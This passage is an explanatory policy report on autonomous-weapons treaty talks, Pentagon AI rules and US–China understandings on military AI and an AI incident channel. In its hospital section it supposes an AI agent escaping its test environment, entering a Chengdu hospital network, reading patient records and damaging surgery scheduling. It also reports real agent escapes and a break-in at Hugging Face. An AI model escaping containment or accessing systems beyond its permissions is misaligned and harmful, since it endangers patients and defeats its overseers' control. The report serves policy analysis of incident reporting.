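| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| A group of 50 countries led by Ireland | 25 days of talks during 2027 | A draft protocol, binding on those that accepted it |
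| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| What the conference agreed | Two years, until 2028 | Undecided |

The larger Irish-led group included Italy, France and Germany, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Reports from the conference put the number of countries that wanted a binding treaty at either nearly 100 or more than 100, while Stop Killer Robots counts 130 worldwide.

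On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK reports that no other country supported the demand. The dispute forced the members into informal talks. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday Russian delegates sought changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. The members reached a deal shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, after negotiating all night.

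The deal asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. The experts will develop it and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". She called the deal a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively (Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

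The new task goes slightly further than the 2023 task, because "elaborating" an instrument should produce a complete text, while the experts previously had to formulate only its elements. But any member can still object to the text, its legal form or its final adoption. Even a protocol that passed all these stages would need the Senate's consent before it could bind the United States.

### Who prevented a binding mandate

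Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia also wasted much of the week on procedure. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while American delegates had looked for a statement everyone could accept (Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). Headlines saying Russia had blocked the treaty therefore described the conduct of the talks fairly but only partly explained the result. The United States had formally proposed a non-binding text on 4 November, and it would probably have resisted a binding mandate even if Russia had cooperated fully.

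The United States made some concessions, accepting two years of work instead of five and a text whose legal form is open instead of one that had to be voluntary. It gave up little, since it can still block a binding protocol in 2028. It is hard to know how firmly the United States would have held out alone, because under a consensus rule a country with similar objections can stay quiet while a louder one blocks the decision.

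Antena 3 lists the American allies South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a new binding law. French and German opposition is hard to reconcile with their support for the Irish-led proposal a month earlier. Both had also joined a United Nations (2025) working paper on behalf of countries ready to negotiate. They may have been willing to negotiate while wanting some of the rules to stay voluntary, as the French compromise suggests. Britain's position was more consistent, because it did not support the Irish statement and had previously argued that existing law was enough.

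China and Iran, by contrast, said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3. They risked little by saying so while Russia and the United States were blocking one. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty.

### The American case and the replies

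According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argues in its working paper that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require armies to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The United States says nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. It also says autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, so restricting it could defeat the purpose of the CCW.

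The ship's gun supports this argument, and so might a missile that detected a school bus and diverted. Treaty supporters reply that general principles leave each army to judge its own weapons. Two armies could assess the drones used over the town, disagree about whether they were legal, and both claim to have followed the law. A specific ban would leave less room for this, just as the CCW's ban on blinding lasers means governments don't have to argue about when blinding a soldier is excessive.

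The United States has also argued that the subject is not ready for a treaty. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that countries still disagreed on basic questions, such as what counts as an autonomous weapon. A broad definition could cover missile defences that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one might exclude every weapon that anyone wants to build. This objection is somewhat weaker now that all 128 members have agreed on the experts' text. Negotiators also usually settle definitions while writing a treaty rather than beforehand.

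A stronger American objection is that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, so an inspector could not be sure which version an army would install during a war. Armies would also have a strong incentive to cheat, because a drone that needs approval cannot attack when the enemy jams its radio link, which happens constantly in Ukraine.

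Treaty supporters have no good technical answer to this. They can point out that most of the laws of war operate without inspectors, and that investigators can sometimes prove a violation from wreckage, recordings and witnesses. A government might also hesitate to equip thousands of soldiers with an illegal weapon, since one of them could reveal it. These checks are more likely to expose widespread use than a secret stockpile. But cheating is just as serious a risk under a voluntary code, so it is a reason to be cautious about any limits and does not explain why Washington prefers voluntary ones.

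The working paper gives two other reasons for that preference. Countries could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and they would avoid creating separate laws for those that ratified a treaty and those that did not. The point about separate laws is correct, but it applies to nearly every treaty. The point about speed is hard to reconcile with the American request for five years. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that timetable and said governments can agree on a whole treaty in 15 months.

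Even a quickly negotiated treaty could come after armies have started using fully autonomous weapons to kill people. It is unclear whether any already do. Experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence of it yet, but activists cited by Texas Public Radio say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones. Such a drone may still wait for a person's approval, and outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone approved a particular strike. This uncertainty affects the politics of a ban more than the law, because armies rarely agree to ban a weapon they have come to depend on.

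### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States restricts its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although people often think it does. It also bans no type of autonomous weapon outright.

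The directive relies instead on testing and senior approval. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before soldiers receive them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that people supervise, such as the ship's gun, from these approvals. The drones over the town would need both approvals, which officials could grant if satisfied that the drones were reliable and lawful. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

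These rules are more detailed than anything CCW members have agreed on, and they give American officers a practical reason to reject unreliable weapons. But a defence secretary can rewrite them without asking Congress or any other country. US policy has moved towards faster adoption. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that Trump's 2025 security strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January 2026 on speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI. The Pentagon has since set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

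The same memo directed officials to write contracts that would let the Pentagon use AI for any lawful purpose. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but did not claim that such weapons were always wrong. Pentagon officials replied that the law already limited what they could do and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operated.

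In late February 2026, after Anthropic rejected a final demand, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

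The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. But the dispute shows that the existing limits are weak. A company's terms of use can restrain the armed forces only while they need that company, and another supplier may accept different terms. The dispute also weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient, because a contract that allowed all lawful uses would have been much less controversial if everyone agreed on what the law required of autonomous weapons.

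### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, while resisting a treaty, the United States presented a voluntary alternative in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Breaking Defense, the declaration's principles were based on Pentagon policies. They covered all military uses of AI because the State Department also saw dangers in software that isn't part of a weapon. For example, a program that wrongly reports an enemy attack could lead to war.

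The final version of the declaration, from November 2023, contains ten measures. Governments that endorse it should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They should also train staff not to trust the software blindly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unexpected ways. The declaration doesn't ban any weapons or set up inspections. An early draft promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

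Nearly 60 countries, most of them American allies or partners, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Officials from the endorsing countries began meeting in 2024 to compare how they were carrying out its measures. These meetings could help smaller armies that had no testing rules of their own, and they gave the United States a way to spread its standards among countries that might fight beside it.

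The declaration has no expiry date and no penalties, so a government can endorse it indefinitely and still ignore it. Its present status is therefore hard to judge from the list of endorsers, and the Trump administration's behaviour is more informative. In December 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The exchanges were on a subject close to that of the United States' own declaration, and they could not have bound anyone.

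The Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. The United States voted against this as well, but so did Britain, France and Russia. Nuclear powers generally resist General Assembly demands about their arsenals, so this vote is weaker evidence of Trump's policy on AI. The Biden administration had already promised, as national policy, to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

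### The REAIM summits

The American declaration developed alongside a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a voluntary statement.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the statement | Endorsed the statement |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the statement | Did not endorse it |
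| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |

In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the statement, according to BTW Media, compared with about 60 in Seoul. The statement called for human control of military AI, a clear chain of command and thorough risk assessments. According to CIGI, it also drew on a report in which an international commission of experts recommended that AI never have the power to authorise a nuclear strike. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own requirements, so the United States probably refused to sign more because it distrusted international rules than because it objected to particular measures.

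Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if they cooperated.

Suppose two countries each value mutual restraint at 3 points and an unrestricted race at 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. A voluntary statement does not change these numbers, but inspections or penalties could, by making it harder to gain from racing alone.

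This model fits some uses of military AI better than others. An army that tests its weapons thoroughly protects its own soldiers, whatever its enemies do. In the 2003 Iraq war, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Voluntary rules can help with testing and training because countries have their own reasons to improve both, but such rules are much less likely to persuade a country to give up a weapon that would help it win.

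### A treaty without the major powers

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban the mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty banning all mines designed to kill people, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States joined the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have blocked a treaty that lacked them. It had no veto in these talks, and when the other governments refused the exceptions, it did not sign.

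After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty in 15 months, from February 2007 to May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

Both treaties still affected American behaviour. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and several presidents moved its policy closer to the ban. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped producing them after orders fell and the weapon became controversial. But the United States abandoned this restraint during the war in Ukraine, sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approving the transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

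An independent treaty on autonomous weapons looks feasible. More than 70 countries are ready to negotiate on an existing text, and 163 supported the October resolution. Campaigners have proposed one for years. Fortune (2021) reported that some saw the failure of that year's conference as an opportunity, and Amnesty International UK noted that ministers from Austria and New Zealand were already calling for new law. The General Assembly could start the negotiations by majority vote, or a few governments could invite the others, as Canada did.

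However, a country that supports a resolution would not necessarily sign such a treaty. Some governments want rules only if Russia and the United States accept them too. European countries that are rearming against Russia would be especially reluctant to give up a weapon on their own. The new CCW mandate may also delay a treaty, because governments that want to include the major powers can reasonably ask to wait until 2028.

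The treaty would also do less at first than the landmine ban did. Landmines were an old weapon of limited value to rich armies, and the injuries they caused to civilians were visible in many countries. Autonomous weapons are new, and the leading armies expect to rely on them. Mines are also recognisable objects that members could count and destroy, whereas members of an autonomous weapons treaty would have to prove they had not installed certain software.

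The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017, may be a closer political precedent. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it or given up its arsenal. But autonomous weapons depend more on international trade than nuclear weapons do. A treaty could forbid its members from helping anyone make a banned weapon, as the landmine treaty does. Austria, one of the seven countries that pushed for a quick treaty, makes engines for several types of military drone. Losing some foreign parts would not stop the United States or China from building autonomous weapons, but it could make the weapons more expensive for smaller armies.

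A treaty would also give governments that buy weapons a common standard to demand. An American company that wanted to sell drones to member countries might design them to require human approval, even if the Pentagon did not ask for this. The main difficulty is that the company could sell the Pentagon the same drone with different software.

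## US–China understandings on military AI and AI incidents

President Trump discussed military AI with President Xi in Shenzhen in the same week that American diplomats in Geneva resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. In September they had also agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI accidents. Neither understanding is a treaty, and the two governments have published very little about how either would work.

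| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objections to American chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed guardrails | The leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
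| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control; no specific military pledge |

### From Geneva to Lima

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no joint projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House and the State Department led the American side, which mainly wanted to discuss safety and misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side and treated AI as one part of the wider relationship. Ryan Hass, a former White House China official, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva*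 (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

A more definite result came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House (2024). China's summary of the meeting included the same point. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022, so the main news was that China had joined them.

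The Lima promise covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but not the warning systems leaders use to judge whether they are under attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A country could replace an officer in Petrov's role with software and still keep the promise, as long as a person gave the order to launch. The two presidents also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, but did not explain what this required.

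### The summits in Beijing and Washington

At first, the Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the AI talks, and chip controls dominated its dealings with China on AI. This changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and a few days later China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

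Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was hard for two competitors to adopt them. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. This is probably the easiest subject for them to agree on. David Edelman of MIT told Hass in Geneva that both governments worried about such groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thought they had enough shared interest to discuss this without trusting each other.

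Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated the details from 20 to 23 September, just before and during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House then announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese version of the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says AI instead of SI and is otherwise almost identical.

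The accounts also appear to differ on whether the dialogue has started. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* says the American government plans "inaugural" talks in November. But China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House called the November meeting the "next exchange", which supports the Chinese account.

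Neither government defined an AI incident, explained how the channel would operate or named the agency that would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The article also reports Trump saying that he had spent little of his time with Xi on AI, and that the United States was too far ahead to share its advances.

The channel is probably not operating yet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Neither government is known to have announced by late November that the channel had opened, or to have confirmed that the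 next round of the dialogue took place. The two governments may have tested a line privately, but other countries and AI companies would have no way of knowing.

### An AI agent in a foreign hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening. The agent escapes its test environment, as several did in 2026, and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, where it is already Saturday morning. It reads patient records and, a few hours later, damages the system that schedules surgeries.

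First the company has to notice the break-in and report it to its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both countries would need rules requiring such reports. The United States has no general federal law requiring them. California has required reports since January 2026, but its definition of a critical incident depends largely on death, injury or the risk of a catastrophe, so a break-in in which an agent only read the records might not count. If an incident does count, the company normally has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The report goes to a state office that does not conduct diplomacy with China.

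China might learn of the break-in sooner, because its rules require operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But the hospital would know only that it had an intruder. It could easily mistake an American company's accident for an attack by American intelligence, the kind of misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent.

Experts disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo thinks that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent could be enough, in which case the United States would have to warn China as soon as it knew the agent was inside the hospital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the warning might come only after the agent had damaged the scheduling system.

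A low threshold produces earlier warnings, but also many more of them. If American companies discovered 200 cases of unauthorised access in China each year and five caused serious harm, Triolo's threshold would produce about four alerts a week, nearly all for cases that caused no serious harm. Officials might stop reading them carefully. The governments could avoid this by sending minor cases to technical staff in a routine report and keeping the urgent line for agents that are still active or have reached a hospital, a power grid or a similar target.

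The alert should go first to people who can stop the intrusion. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. In the United States, they might work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the government's cybersecurity agency. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Bessent and He would be poor first contacts for a hospital with a computer problem, but they could help if the incident became a diplomatic dispute.

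The hospital would need to know when the agent entered, which accounts it used, what it changed and whether it was still running. The company could keep secret the model's weights, the design of its test and how it monitors its agents, because the hospital would not need that information.

The software flaw that let the agent in is harder to handle. If the United States described it, Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals that run the same software, but saying nothing could let another intruder use it in Chengdu. Before disclosing the flaw, the American government could ask the software's maker to prepare a fix and meanwhile tell the hospital which machines to disconnect. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

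China would also have to believe the warning. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a government caught carrying out a deliberate attack could claim that an agent had escaped. A warning that arrived before the hospital noticed anything would be more credible than an explanation afterwards, and the agent's activity logs would help support the warning. The companies and governments would therefore need to agree in advance which logs they could share.

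The channel would be much less useful for models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the developer probably wouldn't know, so Beijing would have nothing to report.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the summit. He said the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

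No joint text appears to exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's general remark that the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention a military agreement. Trump spoke publicly of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but those remarks did not define a military commitment either. In Geneva that week, the American delegation said only that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

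China may well accept the pledge, since it has long called for human control of AI weapons. But without its confirmation, the only detailed evidence of the agreement is one American official's description, and he described it in three ways with different consequences:

| Use of AI | Humans involved in any military decision | No autonomy in major military actions | A human involved in launching a major operation |
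|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Possibly forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An officer releases drones that choose their own targets for a day | Probably forbidden | Forbidden if the attack is "major" | Allowed |
| Software proposes targets and an officer approves each one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The strictest version would go further than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a person to approve every attack. The United States would have been unlikely to accept such a requirement in Shenzhen while resisting binding limits in Geneva. The version about launching an operation requires the least and best fits American policy.

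"Major" is just as hard to define. The leaders could have meant attacks above a certain size, attacks on certain targets or anything likely to start a war. These definitions can cover very different attacks. A single drone could sink a warship, which would be a small attack with enormous consequences, and an AI agent could disable a missile-warning radar without firing a weapon.

A person can also be involved without having much control. Suppose that software proposes 600 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift. The officer has:

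8 × 3,600 ÷ 600 = 48 seconds for each target

That might be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but not to check where the information came from. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their opponents.

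*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor the pledge. It would be as hard for outsiders to check as a treaty on autonomous weapons, because whether a drone needs human approval depends on its software. After an incident, a government could show records of who had approved an attack, but the records might reveal how its forces operate, and the other side might suspect they were false. The two armed forces could still brief each other on their approval rules, which would not detect cheating but would give each a better idea of what the other meant by human control.

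### Could the pledge prevent a war?

A sceptic could say that the pledge changes nothing. The Pentagon already has its own rules on human judgment, and neither country wants a computer to start a war without its leaders' knowledge. The pledge also seems to leave American plans for military AI intact. The government has not announced any change to them as a result of the understanding, and Frudd reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

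The pledge could still reduce dangerous guesses about the other side. If American commanders think Chinese drones will fire automatically when American ships come close, they have a reason to let their own weapons fire first. Chinese commanders have the same reason if they think this of American weapons. A believable promise that people decide when to attack would give both sides more time. China has published less than the United States about how its forces approve autonomous weapons, so a Chinese promise could be more informative, if China confirmed making one.

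A believable promise that a person will approve every attack could also make an accident more dangerous. Suppose a faulty Chinese drone fires on an American ship near Taiwan. If Washington is convinced a person must have approved the attack, it may be quicker to treat it as deliberate. Beijing would need a fast way to explain that the drone had malfunctioned, and some evidence for it.

The September summit partly addressed this problem. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But they have not said whether they would use the military line or the AI incident channel if a military drone malfunctioned. The officials responsible for each could lose time deciding which of them should respond.

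Scepticism about the pledge as it stands is mostly justified. It requires little of the United States, China has not publicly confirmed it, and nobody can verify compliance. It would be more valuable if the two governments put it in writing, with examples of what it forbids, and connected it to a working crisis line.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with similar dangers during the Cold War. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum establishing a direct link. It used a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone line because written messages were easier to translate and gave leaders time to think. The memorandum's annex specified the cable route, the backup radio link and how each side would encrypt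 its messages. The link opened that August, about ten weeks after the signing.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet leaders could have thought the aircraft were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were going to investigate the attack. The message required little trust between the two governments, because the Soviet navy could see where the aircraft went.

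The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by regulating behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other, to signal dangerous manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The 1972 deal was an executive agreement, so it did not need the Senate's consent.

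The AI incident channel could be modeled closely on the hotline. The two governments could write a short memorandum naming the offices that would receive alerts, the information an alert should contain, and how often staff would test the line. They would not need to reveal how their models work.

The Shenzhen understanding has less in common with the 1972 agreement, because a ship's crew can see a gun pointed at them but not whether a person approved a drone's flight. The two governments would get closer to the naval model by agreeing on visible behaviour, such as keeping armed drones a set distance from each other's ships, whoever or whatever controls them. Officers could check this with radar and discuss violations at regular meetings.

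Past crises between the United States and China also show that a communication line is useless if one side does not answer. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries resumed high-level military contacts only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Beijing has often treated communication as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when Washington most wants it. A rule requiring technical staff to acknowledge every AI alert, whatever the political situation, would be a modest but important protection.

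### Chip controls and the talks

China brought up US chip export controls at the first AI talks in 2024, and they have affected the relationship ever since. The Beijing summit of May 2026 took place during a partial truce. The United States had eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its own export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

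On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

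The summit went ahead anyway, and Xi called for more coordination on AI risks. This suggests that chip disputes do not automatically stop the talks. China may have a reason to keep talking, because it hopes that Trump will restrain the officials who want tighter controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described Trump as Xi's "best option" for restraining them.

China's commerce ministry says the AI dialogue operates under the existing mechanism for trade talks, which Bessent and He also lead. This gives AI experts access to influential senior officials. But if the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could collapse too, even though neither country would be less worried about an escaped agent. The naval officers who reviewed incidents after 1972 did not also negotiate trade, which probably helped their meetings continue through later crises. The United States and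 China could similarly protect the incident channel by giving its daily work to technical agencies.

Competition also limits what each side will tell the other. Bessent said in November that the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing models before release. That would help both countries find dangerous abilities, but a competitor can also learn from a good test how to make a model more capable. American officials trying to preserve a lead of several months may share general methods and withhold the most useful tests. China may see safety talks as another way to slow it down, especially when the United States tightens chip controls in the same week.

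Bessent told CNBC that AI attacks came from "dangerous" Chinese models and that American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against them. But OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July. An incident channel requires each government to admit mistakes by its own companies, which is harder if it has told the public that only the other side's models are dangerous.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Tariffs may take up much of the meeting, because the trade truce has a deadline of 10 January. Even setting a date for opening the channel and naming the offices that would run it would show progress on the September agreement. The politics could become harder in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls.

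### Could other countries join?

The two governments disagree about where their talks should lead. When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Trump administration wants the bilateral talks but rejects the UN-led system. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might be close to the most the current relationship allows.

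Narrow arrangements between rivals have spread to other countries before. France and Britain set up their own direct communication links with Moscow in the 1960s, and several countries copied the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the 1980s. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, approved a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea.

The closest precedent for an incident channel open to many countries is the convention that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had agreed on the convention, which requires members to report a nuclear accident, directly or through the IAEA, to any country it might affect. The United States and China both joined without having to accept inspections of their nuclear weapons.

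An AI version would help countries such as Australia. It would also fit American policy better than an inspectorate would, because each government would collect reports under its own law. The Trump administration might still object if the UN ran it, so a group of governments could start with a list of contacts and the compatible incident reports that Costa Rica proposed.

Adding members would make secrets harder to keep. Suppose that each government that receives an alert has a 1% chance of leaking details that help hackers. If 50 governments receive the same alert and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

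1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The nuclear convention suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it gives priority to the countries that an accident may affect. In the hospital case, China would receive the technical details, while other members would receive a short notice of what kind of system the agent had entered and whether it was still active. If the agent then appeared in a Brazilian network, Brazil would get the details too.
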